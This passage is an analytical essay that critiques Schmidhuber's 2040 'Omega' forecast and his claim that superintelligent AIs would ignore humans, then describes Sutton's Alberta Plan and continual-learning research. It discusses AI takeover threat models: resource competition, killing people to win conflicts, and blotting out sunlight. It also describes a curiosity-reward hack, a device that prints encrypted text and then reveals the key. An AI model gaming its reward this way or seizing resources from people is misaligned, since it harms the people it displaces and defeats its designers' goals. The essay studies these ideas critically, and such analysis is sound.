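One likely reason is that he was free to choose the events. He gives no rule for what counts as important, and there are many candidates in 13.8 billion years. His list leaves out the first cells with a nucleus, from which all plants and animals descend, because they appeared around two billion years ago, far from any of his dates.

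An older version of the pattern strengthens this suspicion. In his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber halved the intervals instead of quartering them, measured them in lifetimes of 80 years, and also arrived at 2040. That list put the invention of farming 128 lifetimes, or 10,240 years, before Omega, while the newer list puts it about 13,200 years before. Even if each date may be wrong by 10 per cent, the two ranges don't overlap. The older list also included writing, which he then called the most important invention of recorded history. Writing falls between two dates in the newer pattern, and the newer list omits it.

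The date is older than both lists. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber had already put Omega at around 2040 on the basis of great moments in computing, and he called this a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking". He has kept the date for about two decades while changing the evidence for it twice, which suggests that the date came before the evidence.

Most of the events couldn't help to fix the date of Omega. Moving it to 2100 would change the age of the mammals by only 60 years in 220 million. The later points would move to about 1277, 1894 and 2049. Chinese gunpowder weapons would still fit 1277, and electricity and modern medicine would fit 1894. The only past entry Schmidhuber would really lose is the one for 1990, which includes his own laboratory's most celebrated work.

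Schmidhuber has raised some of these doubts himself. In the 2006 paper he pointed out that he was born in 1963, would very much like to see Omega, and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040, which might lead him to notice patterns that suit him. He imagined historians in 1525 looking back at printing (about 1444), Columbus (48 years later) and the Reformation (24 years after that), and concluding that history would converge around 1540. He also suggested that people may give the last few decades as much space in memory as whole centuries before them, which would make history always seem to be speeding up towards the present. He repeated the question in an update (Schmidhuber, 2012), and he still tells readers to be skeptical of the pattern.

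Schmidhuber could be wrong about the date of Omega by centuries and still be right that superior machines will leave people alone. His view of what follows Omega matters more here. He says time won't stop, and adds, "Maybe it's just human-dominated history that will end."

### The reassurance, step by step

In 2017 Philipp Gerbert of the consulting firm BCG asked him whether superintelligence might be dangerous. Schmidhuber replied that most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, since those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. Superintelligent AIs will therefore be interested in other superintelligent AIs, and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". Together with what he has said elsewhere, this gives an argument with four premises:

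1. Agents pay attention mainly to others with similar goals.
2. Superior AIs will share few goals with people.
3. Nearly all matter and energy lies outside the Earth's biosphere, so most AIs will go there.
4. Some AIs will be curious about life and about where they themselves came from.

He concludes that superior AIs will have little reason to harm us.

People do think mostly about other people, and the worst wars have been between groups who wanted the same things. If AIs and humans want different things, that cause of conflict disappears. AIs that found people uninteresting would not hate them, but could still harm them by using them or because they were in the way. A farmer can keep chickens in cages without sharing any goal with them, and a new reservoir drowns beetles that the engineers never knew about.

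Agents with nothing else in common can also compete for resources, which help with nearly any goal. Schmidhuber accepts this, since he expects AIs to leave Earth in search of materials. His argument therefore depends heavily on the resources available in space.

It has a great deal to offer. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

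$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}.$$

The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy. A civilisation that could collect the rest would hardly notice the loss of the Earth's share, so Schmidhuber is right that it would be odd for it to fight us over farmland.

However, the robots will start on Earth, not in the asteroid belt. Schmidhuber himself says companies will build self-replicating machines to make money, and those companies are on Earth, along with the mines, the factories and the customers. The machines would have good reason to use Earth's resources first, because those are within reach, even if they later left for space.

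### Curiosity, and what happens when it runs out

The idea that AIs will be curious about us comes from a theory Schmidhuber has been developing since 1990. The theory is one of his more original contributions, and it is precise enough for us to work out how much protection curiosity would give.

Suppose that a learner stores everything it has observed. If it notices a regularity, it can store the same observations using fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write down, but it makes a huge number of observations of falling apples predictable, so nobody has to record each of them in full. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes to reward the learner for the bits it saves in this way. If $C_{\text{before}}(h)$ is the number of bits it needed to store its history $h$ before learning something, and $C_{\text{after}}(h)$ is the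 number it needs afterwards, then its curiosity reward is

$$r = C_{\text{before}}(h) - C_{\text{after}}(h).$$

Schmidhuber calls this compression progress. A reinforcement learner rewarded for it will seek out things it doesn't yet understand but could learn to understand.

For example, a learner might look at pictures of 1,000 pixels, each black or white. Without a known pattern, it needs one bit to store each pixel. In one type of picture, the pixels come in pairs of the same colour, though the colour of each pair is random. Once the learner spots this, it needs only 500 bits to store one pixel from each pair, plus perhaps 20 bits for the rule.

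| Picture | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar darkness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pairs, when the learner first spots the rule | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| A new picture of pairs, with the rule already stored | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The learner gets no reward for the dark picture because it has nothing left to discover there, and none for the noise because the noise contains nothing to discover. This elegantly avoids the problem that a machine rewarded simply for being surprised may watch television static indefinitely.

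The last row is worrying because it suggests that an AI could get bored with people long before it could predict everything they do. Half of the new picture is still unpredictable, but the learner has lost interest because it has already found the only pattern there was. Likewise, an AI would only have to learn whatever was learnable about us and treat the rest as noise.

Schmidhuber partly admits this in his history of AI, where he writes that some curious AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". Under his theory the fascination could end even sooner, since an agent also drops a subject when it can learn about something else with less effort. But eight billion people keep inventing new jokes, fashions and mathematics, and for all we know there is nothing nearly as interesting within many light years. People might remain worth studying for a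 long time. Nobody has calculated how long, though, and a mind much better than ours at finding patterns would presumably run out of things to learn about us sooner than we would.

He also expects AI scientists to be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. They probably would be, but they could study this without living humans, as historians study the Romans from what survives of them. Under the theory, the learner should store all its observations permanently, so a good enough archive might satisfy an AI's interest in its origins.

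Being interesting to AIs also doesn't necessarily make people safe, as one of Schmidhuber's own examples shows. In *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that we let children play and explore, but punish them when they use a lens to burn ants, and that this is how they come to adopt our values. The child burns the ants out of curiosity, and it takes a parent to protect them. If AIs are far more powerful than we are, it isn't clear who would stop them from harming us.

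Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discuss the theory in *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that Schmidhuber concluded we should give superintelligent AIs the single overriding goal of finding simple explanations. Yudkowsky has long objected that people are a poor source of the reward for doing this. A machine could instead build a device that prints one word repeatedly in encrypted form and later reveals the key. The text looks like noise until the key arrives, then compresses to almost nothing, which earns a large reward. The device can then change the key and start again. Schmidhuber's formula would reward this pointless activity more than watching people.

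Schmidhuber might answer that real agents have goals besides curiosity, a point he makes in his 2008 paper. That answer removes the absurd result but weakens the protection that curiosity offers, because the other goals could easily outweigh an interest in people.

The title of the 2017 interview describes AIs as "very interested in us", which seems to contradict what Schmidhuber told BCG the same year. Both can be true if a few AIs specialise in humans, as a few humans specialise in ants, while most AIs leave. Schmidhuber says roughly this in his history of AI, but adds that AIs which don't go where the resources are "won't have an impact". So the AIs that care about us most would be among the weakest, and might not be able to stop another AI that wanted the Earth for something.

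### What the ants show

Schmidhuber told BCG that being smarter than ants doesn't make people want to kill them. He added that ants still far outnumber humans and that all ants together weigh about as much as all people. He gave no figures, but his argument doesn't depend much on them, since few people would dispute that ants are thriving.

Ants do well as a group, but a man who pours concrete for a patio may destroy a whole colony without noticeably reducing the world's ant population. If AIs treated us this way, humanity might survive while whole cities did not. Humanity's survival would not be much comfort to someone who worries about AI and wants their own family to be all right.

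Ants also have advantages that we lack. They are tiny, breed quickly and live almost everywhere, so getting rid of them would take a lot of work for no benefit. We are large, breed slowly and depend on farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. In these respects we are more like orangutans, which have lost much of their forest to palm oil planters who had nothing against them but wanted the land.

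This is the usual objection to Schmidhuber's view, and he replies that the AIs will want something else. The palm growers had nowhere better to go, whereas AIs will have the rest of the solar system. This is quite a good reply about the distant future. One comment in the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spare humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Even a very slight preference for keeping us alive would then be enough. Complete indifference would not be, because machines that rebuild the whole solar system could cut off the Earth's sunlight without meaning to, unless they cared enough to leave a gap.

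The same commenter is more worried about the early stages, when pollution from very rapid industrial growth could wreck the Earth's climate, and finds this more plausible than the loss of sunlight. Killing most people might also be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially a weak AI that couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. A very powerful AI would gain almost nothing from it. If this is right, Schmidhuber's reassurance is less convincing for the first machines we meet than for those in the far future.

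Unlike ants, people who have built one superintelligence can also build a rival to it with different goals. By Schmidhuber's own reasoning, agents take an interest in potential competitors, so an AI might pay us close attention for as long as we still had the laboratories to build one.

The comparison with ants raises a problem even if the AIs are friendly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that it would be hard for us to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. If you devoted your life to serving an anthill, the ants could presumably make it clear that they wanted more sugar, but they couldn't have an opinion about whether you should vote for a new motorway.

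### From useful tools to the rest of the galaxy

Schmidhuber's talks can move within minutes from AI that helps doctors find tumours to AI that takes over the universe, but he is describing different periods. In the 2024 masterclass he said that the near future would centre on humans, and that AI would develop in a way people couldn't follow only in the long run. He was happiest about medicine. In 2012 his team won a competition to detect dangerous cells in images of breast tissue. The team knew nothing about the subject, and their network learned only from examples.

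Schmidhuber argues that, for the near future, AI has what he calls a commercial bias towards being good. Companies want to sell things and customers buy only what they think is good for them, so about 95 per cent of AI research, he estimates, aims to make people's lives easier. He isn't worried about jobs either, because most are already "luxury jobs" that nobody needs in order to survive, and he expects people to keep inventing more, mostly involving other people. He thinks they won't mind that cleverer beings exist and are busy with their own affairs.

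Schmidhuber is less cheerful about the misuse of AI. When an audience member asked how we could prevent it, he said that we can't, because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions, some of whom are at war. He made this point while discussing drones in Ukraine, and it is also the first step of Sutton's argument.

In Schmidhuber's argument, people are safe at first because AIs are products that someone has to want to buy, and later because the AIs have left for space. But there may be a period in between when the machines are no longer products and haven't yet left. They would be smarter than people, have their own goals, and still draw power from the same grid as everyone else. Neither market demand nor distance would protect people much then. If Schmidhuber's dates are right, this period would fall roughly between 2030 and the early 2040s.

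Schmidhuber's answer for this stage is to raise AIs well. When Tian suggested that AGI might leave no room for trial and error, Schmidhuber replied that one might as well stop having children in case one of them becomes a serial killer. He argued that educating AIs in a friendly and responsible way greatly improves the chances that they will benefit society. He is probably right that education would help, but the comparison with children is no stronger here than when Sutton used it. A serial killer is also one person among many who are about as strong as he is and can arrest him.

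Schmidhuber doesn't want to control the machines tightly, either. He told the masterclass that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will never become as smart as those that have it. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he said that attempts to make sure all AIs are friendly "seem doomed", and that physics and the supply of resources will decide which goals win. This is hard to reconcile with his optimism. If AIs win by gathering resources, the winners will be very good at it, and nothing guarantees that they will leave the Earth's resources alone. Even if nearly all of them left the Earth, the few that stayed could still be a danger to people.

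None of this makes it likely that superior machines would kill us. Schmidhuber gives a good reason to doubt that an advanced civilisation in space would go out of its way to do so, and people who write as if AI must hate us should take that seriously. But he went further, telling Deutsche Telekom that he wasn't worried and that nobody else had reason to worry. His argument supports that only if we get safely through the years before the machines leave.

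### Wanting a replacement

Schmidhuber predicts succession and approves of it, more warmly than his talk of having nothing to fear would suggest. He told Deutsche Telekom that the spread of AI through the galaxy was "really amazing and wonderful and exciting". Asked in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023) for his biggest concern about the acceleration of AI, he said he had none and welcomed it.

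There is also more evidence that Schmidhuber pursues succession than that Sutton does. ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026) introduced him with his ambition since age 15, to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. That could be just a joke about putting himself out of a job, but he also told Deutsche Telekom that he had been trying since the 1980s to build "something capable of replacing me", because he finds the work fascinating and believes that it is the natural next step for mankind. Sutton could give the first reason too. With the second, Schmidhuber comes close to saying that he builds AI to bring about succession, although he was talking about replacing himself and has never said that he wants to take power away from anyone else.

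## The learning agent of the Alberta Plan

Sutton has described the machine he wants to build in far more detail than the future he expects it to bring about. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski's *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) lays out twelve steps towards an agent that never stops learning. The plan covers five to ten years of basic research and is almost entirely technical. But the three also wrote on its first page that they were convinced more far-sighted and complex intelligence would be good for the world overall, so Bowling and Pilarski have endorsed at least a mild version of Sutton's optimism. OaK, the design that shares its name with Oak Lab, began as the plan's eleventh step.

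The plan follows from Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers like to build their own knowledge into machines, which helps for a while. In the long run, though, methods that make good use of more computing power, such as search and learning, work better. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he gave computer vision as an example at MIT. Programmers used to write rules for finding the edges of objects, but networks that learned their own way of processing images did better. So Sutton wants an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world.

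### One stream of experience

As in any reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes and receives a reward, here many times a second. It has no access to the true state of the world beyond what its senses report. It has four main parts:

- **Perception** combines the latest observation with what came before into a state, which is the agent's running summary of its situation. If someone walks behind a pillar, a robot needs to keep that person in its state although its camera no longer shows them.
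- **The policy** picks an action to suit the state.
- **The value function** estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the state.
- **The transition model** predicts which state and reward would follow if the agent took a given action.

All four learn at every moment. The value function, for example, can learn by comparing its estimates from one moment to the next. The plan's later steps judge an agent by its average reward and don't discount distant rewards, since the agent's life has no natural end. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward the agent is used to, $R$ the reward it has just received, and $v$ its estimate for the old state $S$ and the new state $S'$, then the error in its last estimate is

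$$\delta = R - \bar{r} + v(S') - v(S).$$

Suppose a robot usually earns 1 point a second. It turns a corner and earns nothing in that second, but its estimate rises from 10 to 14. The error is $0 - 1 + 14 - 10 = 3$. The error is positive, so the turn went better than expected. The robot therefore raises its estimate for the place it came from and becomes more likely to turn that corner again.

Planning works much the same way, except that the experience is imaginary. The agent uses its model to predict what would happen if it took an action, evaluates the predicted outcome, and adjusts its policy. Planning is slow, so it runs in the background while the policy keeps reacting. Sutton and colleagues compare this to a chess player who waits until she is sure of a move before making it. An agent that needs more time to plan can do something harmless in the meantime.

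"The Alberta Plan for AI Research" uses the term "temporal uniformity" for the rule that an agent learns in the same way at every moment. This rules out the usual practice of fixing a model's weights before release. The paper acknowledges that an agent might sometimes do better by breaking the rule, but favors keeping it because that leaves fewer designs to choose from.

The design also assumes that a single number can express any goal. Sutton calls this the reward hypothesis, and he presented it as one of the foundations of OaK at a conference in 2025, according to notes by the blogger galtay. This is a strong assumption, since someone who wants to be both a good parent and a good scientist may have no fixed rate at which they would trade one for the other. A designer who accepts the hypothesis still has to find the right number, which matters a great deal for safety.

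### The twelve steps

The Alberta Plan often uses the word "feature" for any quantity the agent computes from what it senses, such as how close it is to a wall. In a neural network, each unit (artificial neuron) computes one feature.

| Steps | Subject | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Continual learning | Keep learning as the world changes, and find new features |
| 3–6 | Prediction and control | Predict what will happen and act to raise average reward |
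| 7–9 | Planning | Learn a model and decide which possibilities to think about |
| 10–11 | Self-made abstractions | Invent subtasks, and learn and plan with the skills they produce |
| 12 | Intelligence amplification | Make another agent, possibly a person, cleverer |

The Alberta Plan addresses each difficulty first in the simplest setting where it occurs. Step 1 therefore uses a learner that can only add up weighted features that people have supplied. In step 2, the learner must make its own features from existing ones. It has room for only a limited number, so it must also decide which to discard, perhaps before it has much evidence about them.

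Steps 3 to 6 extend this to an agent whose experience continues over time. It learns to predict many signals besides reward, such as when its battery will run out, and then to choose actions. Planning comes next, and step 8 should produce the first complete prototype. The Alberta Plan predicts that this prototype will be weak and "perhaps not all that impressive", because its model would look only one moment ahead at a time. Steps 10 and 11 are meant to solve this problem, since nobody could plan a holiday one muscle movement at a time.

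In step 12, the agent would help a second agent to think. An early version would mainly supply it with predictions and new features, and a later one would also plan for it. A person helped in this way would resemble the "augmented humans" whom Sutton has named as possible heirs to power. But The Alberta Plan also proposes studying pairs of machines, and it describes its last steps as the least concrete. Step 12 is not a promise that people will share in whatever the first eleven steps produce.

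### One subtask from start to finish

The Alberta Plan calls its method for building abstractions STOMP, short for subtask, option, model and planning. The following example is invented but follows the plan's procedure.

Imagine a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. It gets 50 points for each delivery, and loses 1 point for each unit of energy it uses and 20 points for bumping into somebody. One of its features is 1 when it is standing in front of the lift and 0 otherwise. This feature has turned out to be useful, so the robot ranks it highly and sets itself the **subtask** of getting to the lift. In simplified form, it tries to maximise

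$$R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T + b\,x(S_T),$$

where $T$ is the moment it stops, $x(S_T)$ is the value of the feature at that moment, and $b$ is a bonus that the robot pays itself, say 30 points. The ordinary rewards still count. The quickest way to the lift goes through a crowded canteen, where the robot would use 5 units of energy and probably hit someone, for a total of $-5 - 20 + 30 = 5$. A quiet corridor uses 12 units, for a total of $-12 + 30 = 18$, so the robot learns to take the corridor. If it had ignored its ordinary rewards while working on the subtask, it would have learned to barge through the canteen.

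The solution is an **option**, a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. Here the option is to follow the corridor until the robot reaches the lift. The robot then learns a **model** of the option, which predicts that from the post room it will end up at the lift and lose 12 points on the way.

This makes **planning** much easier. If the robot loses 3 points riding the lift and 5 on the last stretch to the desk, a delivery by lift is worth $-12 - 3 - 5 + 50 = 30$. If it loses 28 points taking the stairs, a delivery by stairs is worth $-28 - 5 + 50 = 17$. The robot can compare the two by considering a few large actions instead of thousands of turns of its wheels. If the lift breaks down, the robot needs to correct only one prediction before it starts using the stairs.

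OaK adds a way to delete what the agent no longer needs. If the building's owners removed the lift, the robot's model of reaching it would no longer help with planning, and the robot would eventually delete the model, the option and the subtask. Another feature could then take their place. The plan also includes an "option keyboard", with one key for each subtask. The agent could press several keys at once, like a pianist playing a chord, to combine skills, such as reaching the lift while carrying a parcel.

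At MIT, Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby going from one toy to another, apparently trying to make a sound happen again. He thinks babies and animals set themselves problems like this all the time when they play, and that no designer could list the problems in advance. This seems right about babies, but it is much less clear that this method will produce anything similar. Sutton helped introduce options in 1999, and researchers have struggled since then to get agents to discover good ones themselves. In OaK, good options depend on good features, and nobody has worked out how to build those from earlier features. galtay lists "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal" as one of the grades Sutton gave to parts of the design.

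### A separate step size for each weight

A network that keeps learning can lose old knowledge when it learns something new, like a person who forgets their French while learning Spanish. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network can also gradually become worse at learning anything new, like a person who finds each new language harder than the last until they can't learn any more. They call this loss of plasticity. Sutton has proposed a solution to each problem, though he often mentions the two problems together.

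The proposed cure for forgetting is to let some weights change faster than others. In step 1 of the plan, the learner makes a prediction $y$, finds out the correct value $y^*$, and changes each weight $w_i$ according to the rule

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y^* - y)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input belonging to that weight and $\alpha_i$ is its step size. Most simple methods use one step size for the whole network. Sutton wants each weight to have its own, and wants the agent to learn these too.

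Suppose a learning agent predicts how many minutes a delivery van will take to cross a bridge. One weight contributes 20 minutes for the crossing, and another adds 10 if there are roadworks. (Each input is 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. The plan also includes rescaling the inputs, which doesn't affect the point.) One day there are roadworks and the crossing takes 50 minutes, so the prediction of 30 was 20 minutes too low.

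| | Before | Shared step size of 0.25 | Separate step sizes of 0.01 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge weight | 20 | 25 | 20.2 |
| Roadworks weight | 10 | 15 | 19.8 |
| Prediction with roadworks | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Prediction without roadworks | 20 | 25 | 20.2 |

Both methods learn equally well from the bad day, since both now predict 40 minutes. But the shared step size has made the van's predictions worse for ordinary days, when the crossing still takes 20 minutes. With separate step sizes, nearly all the change goes into the weight for roadworks, so the predictions for ordinary days barely change.

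The van needs a way to detect that the first weight should have a small step size. Sutton's 1992 IDBD algorithm, one of the methods the plan would build on, adjusts each weight's step size using the history of its corrections. If a weight keeps getting corrections in the same direction, it is moving too slowly, and its step size goes up. If the corrections keep cancelling each other out, they are probably noise, and its step size goes down. So a weight that has been right for years should become hard, but not impossible, to change. Javed told Sequoia Capital about people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, which an agent could never do if its oldest knowledge were completely frozen.

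The van example is easy because each weight has one clear function. In a large neural network, a weight may contribute to thousands of different predictions, and one prediction might require it to stay fixed while another requires it to change. Small step sizes alone can't resolve that conflict. Javed also said that nobody could switch these algorithms on in an existing language model. The step sizes develop along with the knowledge, so a company would have to train a new model from scratch. That would be expensive, and the evidence that the idea works comes mostly from small problems.

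### Continual backpropagation

The evidence on loss of plasticity is much better. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2024 *Nature* paper with Sutton as last author, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained standard networks on very long series of tasks. The networks learned by backpropagation, the usual method, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly.

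For their main experiment they used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell one pair of categories apart, such as cats and houses, then another, such as stop signs and school buses. The 1,000 categories gave about half a million possible pairs. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning. The networks got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which is too simple to benefit from having many layers. The researchers tried many settings and averaged their results over 30 runs, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

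In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on five categories of picture, then added five more at a time until there were 100. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. At first the first network did better, presumably because its earlier learning helped. After about 40 categories it started to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the other network's.

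The most dramatic failure involved a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward for walking forwards. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, so the robot had to adjust its walk. It learned well before the first change and did worse and worse afterwards. Even when the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. The robot learned using PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that AI companies have used to train language models.

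Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the networks had become almost permanently inactive, and that the rest had become too similar to one another. Backpropagation starts from random weights, which provide a variety of features, but the network loses this variety over time. Continual backpropagation works like ordinary backpropagation, except that it restores some of this variety by resetting a tiny proportion of the least useful units to new random values at each step. A new unit starts with no influence on the network's output, so it does no immediate harm, and it is protected from another reset for some time so that it can become useful.

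The method worked very well. It did best of all on the pairs of categories, removed the whole loss in the experiment with 100 categories, and kept the ant walking when the researchers combined it with a penalty on large weights. (Without the penalty, its success with the ant depended heavily on the exact settings.)

However, the penalty on large weights, an old and simple technique called L2 regularisation, also did well on its own. It let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 of the two-category tasks and helped the ant cope with changing floors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that only methods which keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. But L2 regularisation also made the weights so small that the ant couldn't settle into a good way of walking. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes another possible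 solution, based on the observation that linear networks don't lose plasticity, which is to keep a network partly linear without making it too simple to learn anything interesting.

The *Nature* paper also doesn't show that continual backpropagation cures forgetting, which it describes as a different problem. In the experiment with 100 categories, the researchers kept training the network on the old categories to keep forgetting out of the results, and in the experiment with pairs they tested each network only on its current pair. Sequoia Capital's introduction to the interview with Sutton and Javed is therefore misleading when it credits the ideas behind continual backpropagation with making forgetting curable. The method might even make some forgetting worse. For example, a unit that helps a robot deal with fires could look useless for years, and the algorithm might recycle it shortly before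 the robot needs it.

These experiments don't show how well the method would work in a network the size of a modern language model. Dohare and colleagues said a systematic study would be impossible because a single training run costs millions of dollars.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed argue that an agent needs to keep learning after its release because it could never learn enough beforehand. According to Amii's summary of a seminar Javed gave in March 2023, the big world hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best possible way to behave. Sutton and Javed published a paper on the hypothesis in 2024.

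The agent can therefore only have approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. A taxi driver who moves from Rome to Oslo should probably forget some of Rome's streets to make room for Oslo's. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect the hypothesis to stay true as computers improve, partly because an agent with more computing power can also sense the world in more detail and so has more to explain. The world also contains other agents, whose computers are improving too.

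This is why they reject synthetic data, which AI companies generate by computer to train their models when they run short of human writing. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it was "just a big mistake", because the program that produces the data is bound to be tiny compared with the world. He said that he cared what his potential investors were thinking, and that he could not learn this from synthetic data. Javed objected that people have to decide which data are worth generating. If somebody wanted a drone that found its way by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate. A drone could learn from its own flights without those experts.

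Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, pointed out that some companies have trained self-driving cars largely in simulators, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and keep fixing the differences. He would rather have the agent do this itself. He isn't against simulation. The transition model in the Alberta Plan is a kind of simulator, which the agent builds from its own experience and can correct when it turns out to be wrong.

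Huang's example is stronger than this reply suggests. Many valuable problems may be worth a team of engineers, and a simulator can be useful without being complete. Javed's point about human experts is also weaker if AI systems can write and check the exercises themselves. Even if the world is too big to learn in advance, an agent may not have to change its weights. A taxi driver can use a phone to get around Oslo without learning the streets. Language models similarly use information from their input, which Javed accepts as a way of adapting but not as a substitute for learning.

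In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks get larger and learn from more varied data, their internal representations of the world become more alike, possibly because they are all coming to represent the same underlying reality. If so, an agent trained on enough varied simulations might learn what they have in common with the real world and do well there without further training. Both hypotheses may be partly right. An agent could learn the laws of physics once, since they are the same in Rome and Oslo, but it would have to keep learning where the roadworks are, because they move every week.

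### What Keen built while Sutton was there

Keen's work applied these ideas, to some extent, in the physical world. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack described a team of six researchers who had settled on old Atari video games after some false starts. He had first imagined an agent following its curiosity through an endless wall of videos and games, but he decided that the games alone left plenty to solve. A slide in Keen Technologies' *Research Directions* describes the work as "Research, not product".

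In 2013, DeepMind had taught a program to play Atari games from the picture alone. Carmack thought this success hid many problems. Published work typically used 200 million frames of practice, or more than a month of continuous play, whereas a student could learn a game in about an hour. The simulated games also paused until the program chose its move, which the real world does not do. Carmack reported that some of the most advanced methods failed when an action took effect a fraction of a second late.

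So Keen built a robot that plays with a real joystick while watching a screen through a camera. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Sutton and Carmack, explains how to build one for under $1,000. Three small motors work the joystick, and patterns beside the picture signal when the agent has scored. The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to something on the screen, close to a person's reaction time. Much of the effort went into keeping the robot from wearing out its parts. One solution was a fixed reflex that overrides the learning agent when a motor draws too much current.

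In the main experiment, the robot practised each of six games for about five and a half hours, and the team repeated this at least four times per game. It improved at all of them. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in.

The team then moved the policy an agent had learned in six hours on one robot to another robot of the same design. It did worse in all six games. In *Pong*, it moved the paddle in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. It improved in *Pong* and one other game when the team let it keep learning on the new robot, though they had only two or three runs for each. The experiment is a good small example of what Sutton means by a big world, because the two robots were as alike as the team could easily make them, yet they differed enough to make a policy that had stopped learning perform worse.

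The *Physical Atari* agent isn't much of a test of the Alberta Plan, though. It had no learned model, planning or options. It also kept a store of past experiences, called a replay buffer, and learned from random samples of it alongside recent events. The plan states a strong preference for processing each event fully as it happens. The agent was a good version of an existing kind of learner, and *Physical Atari* states that the aim was to find out whether existing algorithms could learn on the robot.

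Replay buffers were a point of disagreement within Keen. Carmack wrote that Sutton and Joseph Modayil were fond of learning without them, but he doubted that such an agent could learn a variety of tasks over days of training. He had good reason to doubt it, because when an agent that had learned one game spent a long time on others and then went back, it started at almost the level of random play. It relearned the game faster than it had first learned it, but Carmack still called the result unacceptable. Replaying old games from memory would be an obvious remedy, and he noted that a computer could easily store everything the agent had ever seen, but Sutton wants to fix the learning process itself.

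This dispute probably had something to do with Sutton's decision to leave for what he called a slightly different path, although he didn't mention it when he announced Oak Lab. In the post quoted by Constantin, he criticised deep learning in general. Carmack was more patient with existing methods in his notes. He found Adam, a standard way of adjusting weights, "surprisingly hard to beat", and reported that a colleague had tried a dozen newer methods without a clear improvement. But he also wondered whether backpropagation was the right foundation at all, so their views were never very different.

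### How far the plan has got

The second step of the Alberta Plan is still unfinished four years into its planned five to ten. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this step, continual learning in deep networks, is almost the most important because it unlocks everything else, and that he hoped to achieve it within the next couple of years. According to The Tech, he said at MIT in May 2026 that reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet, and that this is the main reason he can't show a large example of OaK. He added that the field had needed it for 40 years. He still thinks the core of a general intelligence might fit into about five pages of code.

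The delay is less damaging than it sounds, since *The Alberta Plan* doesn't require researchers to complete the steps strictly in order, and some have worked on the later ones. But nobody has put the parts together. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, which is too strong. DeepMind's MuZero, which the *Physical Atari* paper cites, learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it in 2020. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. MuZero doesn't do that, so the narrower claim is much easier to defend.

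Oak Lab's target of a trillion parameters on 20 watts is further away still. A rough calculation shows why Javed calls it impossible with current technology. Fast memory chips use something like 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to read one bit. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, reading all of them once uses

$$10^{12} \times 8 \times 4 \times 10^{-12} = 32 \text{ joules}.$$

An agent that read all its parameters once a second would therefore need 32 watts for the reading, and more to calculate and learn. With the hundredfold improvement that Sutton expects in ten years, it could read them about 60 times a second on 20 watts. But memory has tended to improve more slowly than processors, so the agent would probably also have to leave most of its parameters unused at any given moment. The brain seems to do this, since only a small share of its neurons fire at once. Javed's forecast of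 five to ten years therefore depends on better algorithms as well as better chips.

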